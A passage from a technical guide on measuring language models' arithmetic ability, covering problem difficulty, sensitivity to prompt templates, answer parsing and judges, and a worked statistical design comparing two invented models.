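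Other features of a problem may make it difficult for a model. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add four numbers and recorded when they learned each digit of the answer. Schoolchildren start with the units, but the networks learned the highest digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the answer starting with the units. In multiplication by a single digit, they learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last.

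People and models also differ in which questions they find hard outside arithmetic. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared question difficulty for students and models on two exams, using more than 3,000 questions from each. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.33, where 1 would mean that students and models found the same questions hard.

An alternative is to estimate difficulty from models' own results. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did this for six sets of questions on mathematics, science and reasoning, using published results from thousands of models. They used a standard formula from educational testing,

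P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. A model has a 50 percent chance when the two are equal, and an 88 percent chance when its ability is 2 units higher. The estimates mostly had little connection with human measures such as school grade. The number of reasoning steps correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematical problems and at −0.08 in another.

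This method becomes circular if the models being compared are also used to define difficulty. Suppose models A and B each get 80 percent of a test right and their errors are independent. If a tester keeps only the problems that A got wrong, A scores 0 percent and B still scores 80 percent. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) notes that anyone can build a test on which a model scores zero, as long as the model makes any errors. Absolute scores on such a test don't measure the model's ability.

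Using models to filter out easy questions can also distort rankings. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tried 18 models as filters and found that the ranking of the tested models could change considerably with the choice of filter. In smaller experiments on questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model lost more accuracy than the others. The medical study has a mild form of this problem, because it counts a question as hard for models if at least two of the leading models in its comparison got it wrong.

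Kordi and colleagues avoided the circularity in one check by testing Qwen3 models, which they had not used to make the estimates. These models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest, so the estimates apply to new models to some extent.

But the formula gives each question a single difficulty for all models, which is a doubtful assumption for arithmetic. The sum 147 + 255 is hard for Mistral and Gemma and easy for Llama-3. If most of the models used for an estimate write single digits, the estimate will reflect how hard the question is for them and may be wrong for a model that writes three digits at a time. A tester can calculate length, carries and near-threshold columns before any model answers. The tester can then use results from models outside the comparison to check whether problems that match on these features are about equally hard.

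## The same problem under several prompt templates

A tester can ask for the sum of 789 and 445 with "789 + 445 =", "What is 789 plus 445?" or a line of Python code. Each version comes from a different prompt template, a fixed wording into which the tester inserts the numbers. The calculation is the same, so a good measure of arithmetic should give about the same score with each template. Research from 2023 and 2024 suggested that scores could change greatly with the template. Later work traced much of that change to how researchers had read the models' answers.

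### Large swings from small changes

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of prompts, such as capitalization, colons and line breaks. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with another format about 14 percent of the time.

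In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks, often in more than 100 ways per task, and collected about 6.5 million answers from 20 models. In one set of simple language tasks, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average score of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

Averaging over many subjects can hide such effects. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. Averaged over all subjects, the differences were small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first whatever the template. An arithmetic test is more like a single subject, so the differences between templates may not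 average out.

### How much came from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On five of the benchmarks, they scored the models with both the benchmark's usual automatic rule and a judge. The judge was a language model that decided whether each reply was right, given the question and the correct answer.

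For multiple-choice questions, the usual rule counted the option the model gave the highest probability as the model's answer, without reading a written reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under this rule ranged from 25 percent (the same as guessing among four options) to 90 percent, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with this rule and half a point with the judge.

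The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual rule | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
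| MATH | 7 | 0.959 | 0.965 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a product of evaluation than a flaw in the models. They found the same pattern in two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37 to 56 percent. Scoring therefore probably also caused some of the swings that Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023. They had mostly used the same comparison of probabilities, and their spreads were even larger when they required the reply to begin with the expected answer.

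However, the multiple-choice results don't isolate the effect of scoring, because the task also changed. The models wrote replies when the judge scored them but only had to rank the options under the usual rule. The judge's results may be more stable because writing a reply is a more natural task for a tuned model. Even with the judge, rankings on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, remained fairly unstable.

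MATH, a set of competition problems, allows a cleaner comparison because both methods scored written replies. The automatic rule was a careful parser, a program that finds the answer in the reply, simplifies it and checks whether it equals the correct one. The parser gave almost the same stability as the judge. This is the most relevant result for arithmetic, where parsing is easier because the answer is usually a single number.

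### What a parser accepts and rejects

A parser can still go wrong with a single number. The table shows how three parsing rules handle six possible replies to 789 + 445, which equals 1234. The last two rules delete commas before looking for numbers.

| Reply | Is the answer right? | Whole reply must be 1234 | Last number must be 1234 | Any number may be 1234 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,234 | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
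| The sum of 789 and 445 is 1234. | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| \boxed{1234 | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1234, because 1234 − 445 = 789. | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| 1234 is too high, so it must be 1134. | No | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| The answer is 1134, not 1234. | No | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

A strict rule for recognizing answers makes differences in reply style look like differences in arithmetic ability. Suppose a model calculates correctly 90 percent of the time with each of two templates, but the parser recognizes 98 percent of its right answers with one and 70 percent with the other. The scores will be 88 and 63 percent. A rule that only checks how the reply begins is too lenient, because it will accept 12340 when the answer is 1234.

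Signs need particular care because some models write a typographic minus sign (−) instead of a hyphen. A parser that recognizes only the hyphen would read −5 as 5, and the tester would wrongly attribute the missing-sign error described earlier to the model.

Rules meant to prevent false matches can also reject correct answers. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), the parser for sums and products rejects any answer equal to one of the numbers in the question. This stops it from mistaking a repeated operand for the answer, but it also rejects the correct answer 7 for 7 + 0. Across all 100 ordered pairs of digits, the rule would reject the right answer to 19 additions and 36 multiplications.

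A common compromise is to look for a marked answer first and fall back on looser rules. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a parser that looks for a number after four hash signs, then a boxed number, then the phrase "the answer is", and finally the last standalone number. The parser failed to find an answer in fewer than 0.1 percent of replies, but that figure doesn't count replies where it found the wrong number. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) warns that a search without a marker can pick up a number that the model didn't give as its answer, although a manual check of its own data found no such errors.

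Parsing failure rates can differ greatly between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, a parser based on text patterns found no answer in 47.4 percent of replies from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 1.3 percent of those from Gemma-3 27B. With failures counted as errors, the Llama model couldn't have scored above 53 percent, even if it had answered every question correctly.

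*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) dealt with a similar problem on MATH by using an enhanced parser for two models and the standard one for the rest. This may have made each score more accurate, but it also meant that the models were scored by different rules. Using the enhanced parser for every model would have avoided this.

It also helps to report missing or unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) sorts results into correct answers, wrong answers, replies with no usable answer, and requests that crashed or timed out. It counts the last two groups as incorrect, but readers can see how much of a low score comes from them.

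### Should a model do the marking?

A judge can understand a sentence that a parser can't, but it makes mistakes of its own. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verification, cites a language model that produced 33.6 percent false positives and 16.2 percent false negatives on 500 MATH problems. If these are the shares of wrong answers it accepted and right answers it rejected, then

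measured accuracy = 0.838 × true accuracy + 0.336 × (1 − true accuracy)

If a model's true accuracies under two templates were 90 and 70 percent, the judge's mistakes would make them appear to be 79 and 69 percent. This would cut the difference in half, so low variation in judged scores doesn't prove that the answers are stable.

This probably doesn't explain the ARC-Challenge result. Hua and colleagues had three people check 600 replies, and the judge agreed with them almost perfectly. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also made little difference. Judges can be less reliable when there is no correct answer to compare with. Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 differently worded prompts for rating open-ended replies, and the ranking of four similar models changed under 36 percent of the prompts.

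*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recommends grading with fixed rules wherever they rarely accept wrong answers and rarely reject right ones. Plain arithmetic should meet that condition, since a program can compare two whole numbers exactly. A judge is more useful as a check on the parser. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, used a judge this way until August 2026. When the parser found a formatting error, the platform asked the model to restate its answer. A judge then checked the parser's decisions, and people reviewed the disagreements, which affected fewer than 1 percent of answers. The platform has since moved to a parser based on a judge, but its problems have more complicated answers than the whole numbers in plain arithmetic.

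### Stable averages and unstable answers

The human check also revealed a weakness in the case for stability. Hua and colleagues collected GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under each of the 12 templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 34 questions (68 percent), but on the other 16 its correctness depended on the template. Its average accuracy can still stay about the same if a new template corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong.

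The wording may not have caused all 16 changes, because the researchers changed the solved examples in the prompts along with the template. Some variation may also have been random. If a model had an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right, all 12 results would match on only 69 percent of questions. As with operand order, repeating the same prompt would show how much of the variation is random.

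Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, give stronger evidence that scoring isn't the whole explanation. They asked seven instruction-tuned models whether an item belonged to a short list, using more than 60 million prompts to cover every combination of their wordings, lists and orders. The scorer only had to find yes or no, or true or false, in each reply. It couldn't find an answer in 0.14 percent of replies, while the models got about 1.4 percent wrong overall, so unreadable replies account for only about a tenth of the errors.

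The remaining errors depended on the wording and the order of the list. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered whether "East" was in a list of hearts, clubs and spades, but answered incorrectly when spades came before clubs. Some models did better when the list came first in the question, and others when the item did. These effects are small compared with the swings reported in 2023, since six of the seven models were at least 98.5 percent accurate, but they still involve errors on a task about as simple as adding two digits.

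A change of template can also affect a model without changing its answer. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked different combinations of words in a multiple-choice question and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. From this they calculated interactions, which are the effects words have together beyond their separate effects. They compared the strongest interactions under five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In their case studies, 60 to 80 percent of these interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same.

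Across 50 open models, this internal sensitivity was generally lower in instruction-tuned models than in base models. It was also lower in larger models and when the prompt contained solved examples. Because the measure records relative change, a weak interaction that disappears adds as much to the total as a strong one that reverses direction. The measure is therefore more useful for studying why answers change than for deciding whether an arithmetic score is reliable.

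Researchers haven't settled the dispute. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats prompt sensitivity as a well-documented property of models and reviews ways to train it away. For arithmetic, a tester can avoid much of the disagreement by first making sure the parser reads nearly every reply, then measuring the remaining variation.

### Different templates for plain arithmetic

Few studies vary the wording of plain calculations. *All for One* (2025), a study of how networks carry out mental arithmetic, is an exception. It reports the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-8B with six prompt templates. The operands ran from 0 to 100, and no answer was negative.

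| Template | Addition | Subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare equation | 96.2% | 89.9% |
| "The sum (difference) of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| "What is the sum (difference) of A and B?" | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| "If you add (subtract) A to B, you will get" | 99.9% | 100% |
| Story about cookies | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Python code | 99.9% | 100% |

Subtraction appears 6 points harder than addition when tested with only the bare equation. With any other template, the gap is less than 1 point. The model got every subtraction right even with the ungrammatical instruction to "subtract A to B".

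The bare equation has no words or spaces, while all the other prompts end with a space just before the answer. If the scorer checked only the next token, it would have marked the model wrong for writing a space before the correct number. This is only a conjecture, but the results for Llama-3.1-8B make it more plausible. It got 51.8 percent of subtractions such as 9-4= right, but 95.6 percent of those with three numbers, where the template included spaces. Spacing can't explain everything, though, because Llama-3-8B did worse on the longer subtractions, scoring 74.8 percent.

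Quoting 52 percent as Llama-3.1-8B's subtraction score without naming the template would therefore be misleading. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues avoided relying on one template by using six, four in words and two in numerals.

Writing the numbers as words has a much larger effect. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in number words in three languages. Each prompt contained one solved example in the same form as the question. Median accuracy was 87.4 percent with digits, 36.4 percent in English, 17.9 percent in Spanish and 6.8 percent in Italian.

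They also located the 1 percent of units inside each network that contributed most to its answers in each format. The more a model's units for English problems overlapped with its units for digits, the better it tended to do in English, with a correlation of 0.75. This suggests that the drop reflects a real difference in how the models calculate. But a problem such as "forty-four plus twenty-two" also tests whether the model can read number words, and write them if it copies the form of the example, so it is a poor choice as one more template in a test of calculation.

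Adding solved examples to a prompt sometimes makes little difference. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on three-digit addition and found accuracies of 98.3, 98.5 and 98.6 percent with zero, one and two solved examples. These scores left little room for improvement, so harder problems might show a larger effect. Instructions about the answer's format can matter more. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), asking for an answer in the question's own number format multiplied the odds of success by 0.45 without a hint about that format and by 0.93 with one.

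### Measures of variation across templates

Suppose a tester gives three models the same problems with four templates and gets these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare equation | 60% | 86% | 80% |
| Question | 92% | 88% | 82% |
| Instruction | 94% | 87% | 83% |
| Code | 94% | 87% | 79% |
| Mean | 85% | 87% | 81% |
| Worst template | 60% | 86% | 79% |
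| Best template | 94% | 88% | 83% |
| Standard deviation | 14.5 points | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

The standard deviation measures how far a model's scores typically fall from their mean. To calculate it, the tester squares each score's difference from the mean, averages the squares and takes the square root. For model A, the differences are −25, 7, 9 and 9 points, so the standard deviation is the square root of 209, or about 14.5 points.

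Rank correlation measures whether two templates put the models in the same order. For K models without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (K × (K² − 1))

The models rank B, C, A under the bare equation and A, B, C under the other three templates, including the question. The two rankings differ by 2 places for A and by 1 each for B and C, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Of the six pairs of templates, the three that include the bare equation have a correlation of −0.5 and the other three have a correlation of 1, so the average is 0.25.

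Rank correlation also depends on which models the tester includes. On GPQA Diamond, when the judge scored the answers, the average correlation was 0.50 for the four open models but 0.90 after Hua and colleagues added three commercial ones. Models with very different scores tend to keep their order when the template changes, so a high correlation across a wide range of models is weak evidence that two nearly equal models will keep theirs.

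### The average or the best?

In the example, model B has the higher mean and model A has the higher best score. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing the measure by its purpose. A company that will put one fixed prompt into a product can look for the best template for each model. A developer reporting on a new model should use the average, which shows how well it copes with different wordings. For a product in which users see and change the prompts, they propose a combined score,

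best × (1 − (best − mean))

which gives 0.86 for model A and 0.87 for model B.

A model's best score can be far from typical. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74 percent with its best template but averaged 17 percent. The best score is also biased upwards, because choosing the highest of several scores favors good luck as well as good wording. If 12 templates all had a true accuracy of 80 percent and the tester tried each on a separate set of 100 problems, the highest score would be about 86.5 percent on average. Using the same problems for every template reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

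*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the best prompt changes with the sample of questions. The study tested three open models with 20 prompts on GSM8K and MMLU, using five random sets of 50, 100 or 200 questions. For Mistral-7B on 200 GSM8K questions, the prompt rankings from different sets had an average correlation of 0.876, but only two of the ten pairs of sets agreed on the best prompt. Poor prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones had scores too similar to show which was best.

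They suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its mean score minus a penalty for variation between sets. On questions held out from the selection, prompts chosen this way scored higher than prompts chosen by the mean in six of 18 comparisons, lower in four and the same in eight, which is a modest gain. It is more important to choose the template on one set of problems and report its score on another, as Mizrahi and colleagues also advise.

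For comparing two models' arithmetic, the mean is usually the better headline figure because it doesn't depend on how hard the tester searched for a good prompt. The best score tends to rise with every template tried. The individual scores should still appear beside the mean, since model A's mean of 85 percent doesn't represent any of its four results. The replies to the worst template deserve a separate look, because a score of 60 percent may come from a parser that missed a third of the right answers.

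Polo and colleagues propose reporting the median score across templates and other points in the distribution, such as the score that 95 percent of templates exceed. To save money, they estimate this distribution from a small sample of answers. Their formula assumes that each template shifts the log odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. A template that lowers accuracy only on subtractions with negative answers would violate that assumption. Short calculations take so little compute that a tester can usually run every problem with every template instead of estimating.

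### Near-copies of one template

A mean over many templates can give false confidence if most of them are nearly the same. Suppose the tester in the example adds three rewordings of the question template, and each gives the same scores as the original. Model A's mean rises from 85 to 88.0 percent and model B's from 87 to 87.4, so A now scores higher than B. The average rank correlation also rises, from 0.25 to 0.57, even though the rewordings add no new information about the models.

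A simple formula shows how little near-copies add. If the effects of n templates on a model's score all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent templates. Twelve templates with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1.

The MATH templates of Hua and colleagues differ mainly in whether the problem follows a heading such as "Problem" or "Task" and whether the prompt ends with "Answer:" or "Solution:". The 12 templates contain only eight wordings, and the rest of the variation comes from the solved examples. The high rank correlation on MATH is therefore good evidence that models tolerate a changed heading, but weak evidence about whether they tolerate a switch from an equation to a question.

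*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that robustness depended on the model, the dataset and the kind of prompt change, and recommends testing several kinds of change. An average over templates, like the one in the subtraction study, hides these differences. The defence of the 100-digit addition test, that no other prompt gave significantly better accuracy, is weak unless those prompts differed in more than a few words.

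## A worked design for comparing two models

Suppose a tester wants to compare two base models, Digit and Chunk. Digit reads and writes each digit as a separate token, while Chunk splits numbers from the left into tokens of up to three digits. Both models and all their results are invented.

### State the question

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to settle the purpose of a test before they design or run it. For arithmetic, the purpose determines what has to match:

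| Question | What has to be the same | What may differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two models calculates better? | Problems, templates, scoring, room for working | Everything inside the models, including their tokenizers |
| Does one model find subtraction harder than addition? | Length of the numbers and answers, sign, carries or borrows, wording | The operation |
| Did further training help? | Problems, templates, decoding settings, token limit | The training |

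The question in this example is of the first kind: which model is right more often when it adds or subtracts whole numbers of three to five digits without written working? The test can't show whether the tokenizers cause any gap in accuracy, because the models also differ in their training.

### Choose the range

The two models share a single-token range of only 0 to 9, which gives 100 ordered pairs. The tester could use all of them and avoid sampling error, but the result would cover only single digits, and none of the subtractions would need a borrow.

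The alternative is to match the problems by digit length and report how each model splits them into tokens. In 48213 + 356 = 48569, Digit reads eight number tokens and writes five. Chunk reads three (482 · 13 and 356) and writes two (485 · 69).

The example's first three groups pair numbers of equal length, with three, four and five digits respectively. These lengths cover every remainder after division by three, which guards against the cycle seen in GPT-5. A fourth group pairs a five-digit number with a three-digit one, because pairs of equal length can't show whether a model does better when the longer number comes first.

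Drawing numbers uniformly from the whole range would undo this balance. *Recursion of Thought* (2023) instead draws the logarithm of the number uniformly, which makes the lengths about equally common. Carries and answer lengths would still vary at random, so the example fixes those too.

### Count the cells and fill them

A cell is a stratum whose problems are alike in every listed respect. Two operations, four combinations of lengths, two answer lengths, and the presence or absence of a carry or borrow make 32 possible cells before operand order comes in. Not all of them can exist:

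| Operation | Answer, compared with the longer number | Carry or borrow? | Equal lengths (3, 4 or 5 digits) | Five digits and three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Same length | No | 412 + 356 = 768 | 52413 + 356 = 52769 |
| Addition | Same length | Yes | 418 + 356 = 774 | 52418 + 356 = 52774 |
| Addition | Longer | No | Impossible | Impossible |
| Addition | Longer | Yes | 718 + 456 = 1174 | Left out |
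| Subtraction | Same length | No | 768 − 415 = 353 | 52768 − 415 = 52353 |
| Subtraction | Same length | Yes | 762 − 415 = 347 | 52762 − 415 = 52347 |
| Subtraction | Shorter | No | 768 − 715 = 53 | Impossible |
| Subtraction | Shorter | Yes | 762 − 715 = 47 | Left out |

Five cells are impossible to fill. The example also leaves out two cells that have plenty of possible problems, because the problems in each are all of one unusual kind. A five-digit number plus a three-digit number has a six-digit sum only if the larger number starts with 99, and a five-digit number minus a three-digit number has a four-digit answer only if the larger number starts with 10. Each kind makes up 0.6 percent of such pairs. If these cells were included, they would count as much as any other, and a low score in them might be due to the leading 99 or 10.

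That leaves 25 cells, 21 with operands of equal length and 4 with operands of unequal length. The tester draws random pairs of the right lengths and sorts them into cells until each cell has eight different pairs, discarding any surplus. Some cells fill slowly because few pairs qualify. For example, only about 2 percent of random pairs of five-digit numbers can be subtracted without a borrow and have a difference of fewer than five digits.

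A cell may also have too few possible pairs. Among single digits, only 20 pairs of different digits have a two-digit sum, so a plan that needs 50 could not be met. The tester should then use every pair once and report the smaller number. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) balanced its training data by digits and carries, and used all 100 multiplications of two single digits. Repeating problems to fill the gap would make a few count many times, as probably happened with the duplicates in Dalton's test.

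Splitting problems only by whether they involve a carry is crude, because columns near the carrying threshold seem to matter more than the number of carries. Stratifying by these columns too would roughly double the number of cells. The tester can easily record them for every problem instead and check the balance afterwards.

### Ask in both orders and under five templates

The 25 cells contain 200 number pairs. Asking each in both orders makes 400 problems, with 176 additions, 112 subtractions with positive answers and 112 with negative answers. Each problem goes into five templates, and each prompt gets a fresh context:

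- an equation: 345 - 678 =
- a question: What is 345 minus 678?
- an instruction: Calculate 345 - 678.
- a sentence to complete: 345 minus 678 equals
- a line of code: print(345 - 678)

An instruction such as "Subtract 678 from 345" would be a poor choice because it reverses the order in which the model reads the numbers, making it hard to separate the effect of wording from that of operand order. The prompts contain no solved examples because these could favour one order or one sign.

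Both models get the same five templates, which the tester chooses before seeing any scores. Choosing the best template afterwards is unreliable because, as Du and colleagues found, the best one often changes with the sample of questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science argues, however, that a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor measure of what the model can do. Its guidance therefore allows prompts to differ between models if the aim is to find each one's best performance, but calls for the same scoring throughout. A tester with that aim should adjust the prompts on problems outside the test, which are easy to generate in arithmetic.

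### Fix the scoring and the token limit

The test uses exact match. The parser accepts commas and both kinds of minus sign. It takes the first complete number in the reply, or the first one after an equals sign if the model repeats the problem. Taking the last number would suit a chat model better, but a base model often writes a new problem after answering.

The tester tries the parser on a few dozen spare problems, reads the replies and then freezes the parsing rule. They count replies without a readable number as wrong, report the total separately and also recalculate the scores without those replies. Hou and colleagues excluded replies they couldn't parse, which made up as much as 9 percent for some models. Counting those replies as wrong instead changed their estimates of the length at which accuracy collapses by at most 5 percent.

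The longest possible answer has six digits, which takes six tokens for Digit and two for Chunk. A limit of 30 tokens leaves both room for a few extra words. If the models could write out their working, the limit would matter much more. In Dalton's tests, the last-stage version of Olmo 3 was still gaining correct answers as the limit approached 2,048 tokens, while the first-stage version had levelled off, so a lower limit would have changed the gap between them.

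### How much 2,000 answers are worth

Each model gives 2,000 answers. Suppose Digit gets 1,600 of them right, or 80 percent. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) = 0.9 points

But five answers to one problem are far from independent. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.8. Then, if Digit solves a problem under one template, it has a 96 percent chance of solving it under another, and if it fails under one, it has only a 16 percent chance under another. As with near-copies of a template, the correction is to divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, called the design effect, here with m answers per problem and a correlation of ρ:

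2,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 476

The standard error rises to √(0.8 × 0.2 / 476) = 1.8 points, twice the first figure.

The value of 0.8 is an assumption, but similar values occur in practice. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models judged the same item ten times. Changes in wording might lower the correlation, so a tester should estimate it from the results. The effect grows with the number of related questions. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions come from each rule, and their results correlate at about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, so thousands of questions give only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

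More templates would hardly make Digit's score more precise. With a correlation of 0.8, 400 problems would give only as much precision as 500 independent answers, even with an unlimited number of templates. Spending the same 2,000 answers on 1,000 problems with two templates each would give as much precision as 1,111 independent answers. The reason to use five templates is to find out whether the wording matters.

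More problems, in turn, don't remove the error from the choice of templates. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the two parts, which in simplified form are

variance of the score = (variance between problems / number of problems) + (variance between templates / number of templates)

If templates typically shift a score by 2 points, using five of them leaves an error of 2/√5 ≈ 0.9 points, however many problems the tester adds. This error matters only for claims about wordings other than these five, and it may be small. On MMLU, Messing attributed about 80 percent of the variance to the questions and 2.7 percent to the prompts, though the four prompts used gave similar scores.

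### Clustered standard errors

The calculation so far treats 345 + 678 and 678 + 345 as unrelated, but a model that solves one will often solve the other. The unit should therefore be the number pair, which has ten answers. If answers to opposite orders correlate at 0.3, the design effect becomes 1 + 4 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3 = 5.7, and Digit's standard error rises to 2.1 points.

A clustered standard error takes care of this without any assumed correlations. The tester averages the ten answers for each number pair and treats the 200 averages as the data:

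standard error = standard deviation of the averages / √200

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a more general formula for clusters of unequal size. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it reports a standard error of 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions are treated as independent and 1.62 points when each problem's translations are treated as a cluster. A mixed-effects regression, like the one used for digits in other scripts, can also account for related answers.

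### Compare the models on the same problems

Suppose Chunk gets 1,680 answers right, or 84 percent, with a clustered standard error of 2.0 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of √(2.1² + 2.0²) = 2.9 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for Chunk's 4-point lead would run from −1.7 to 9.7, so we could not tell which model is better.

This ignores that both models answered the same problems. The tester can therefore pair their results, as with the two operand orders. *Who Gets Named* (2026) warns that a design effect calculated for single scores corrects such a comparison in the wrong direction. The tester should instead apply the design effect to the paired differences, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does.

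In the example, the tester subtracts Digit's average from Chunk's for each number pair. If the 200 differences have a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 25/√200 = 1.8 points. The interval then runs from 0.5 to 7.5, so Chunk's lead is now unlikely to be due to chance.

A permutation test checks this result more directly. If the models were equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The tester randomly flips the signs of the 200 differences, thousands of times, and counts how often the mean is at least 4 points from zero in either direction. Here that would happen about 2.5 percent of the time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free statistics program for model evaluations, includes both this test and McNemar's test. McNemar's test is a formal version of the coin-toss check for operand order, and it suits designs with one right-or-wrong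 answer per problem.

The example is still rather small. A tester needs about (2.8 × 25 / δ)² number pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of δ points, which is 306 pairs for a gap of 4 points and 1,225 for a gap of 2. With 200 pairs, the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more, so detecting Chunk's lead was partly luck. Repeating each question and averaging the answers can help if the models answer with random sampling. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates that pairing or averaging alone lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, while using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

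A single cell can't support a conclusion on its own, because with operand order included it has only eight problems. If a model solves all eight, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty about the model's accuracy. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for such small samples. For eight right out of eight, the Wilson interval runs from 68 to 100 percent. Searching many cells for a significant gap also makes false positives more likely. When Chandrahas compared nine published MMLU scores and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were no longer significant, even with 14,042 questions.

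### Equal or natural weights

Chunk's lead comes entirely from subtractions with negative answers:

| | Digit | Chunk | Chunk's lead | Share with equal weight per cell | Share in a shop's records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 94% | 91% | −3 points | 44% | 80% |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 90% | 86% | −4 points | 28% | 18% |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 48% | 71% | +23 points | 28% | 2% |
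| **Score with equal weights** | 80% | 84% | +4 points | | |
| **Score with the shop's weights** | 92.4% | 89.7% | −2.7 points | | |

The last column of shares weights each kind of problem by how often it occurs in the records of a hypothetical shop that wants to use one of the models. With these natural weights, Digit scores higher. If additions and positive subtractions stay in the same proportion to each other, Chunk scores higher only when more than about 12 percent of the answers are negative.

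The reversal is less certain than it appears in the table, because four-fifths of the shop's weight falls on the additions, which come from only 88 number pairs. If the standard error of the reweighted gap is 1.4 points, the interval for Digit's lead runs from about −0.1 to 5.4 points. The calculation also assumes that the shop's additions are about as hard as those in the test. A tester who plans to use natural weights should include more of the common problems from the start.

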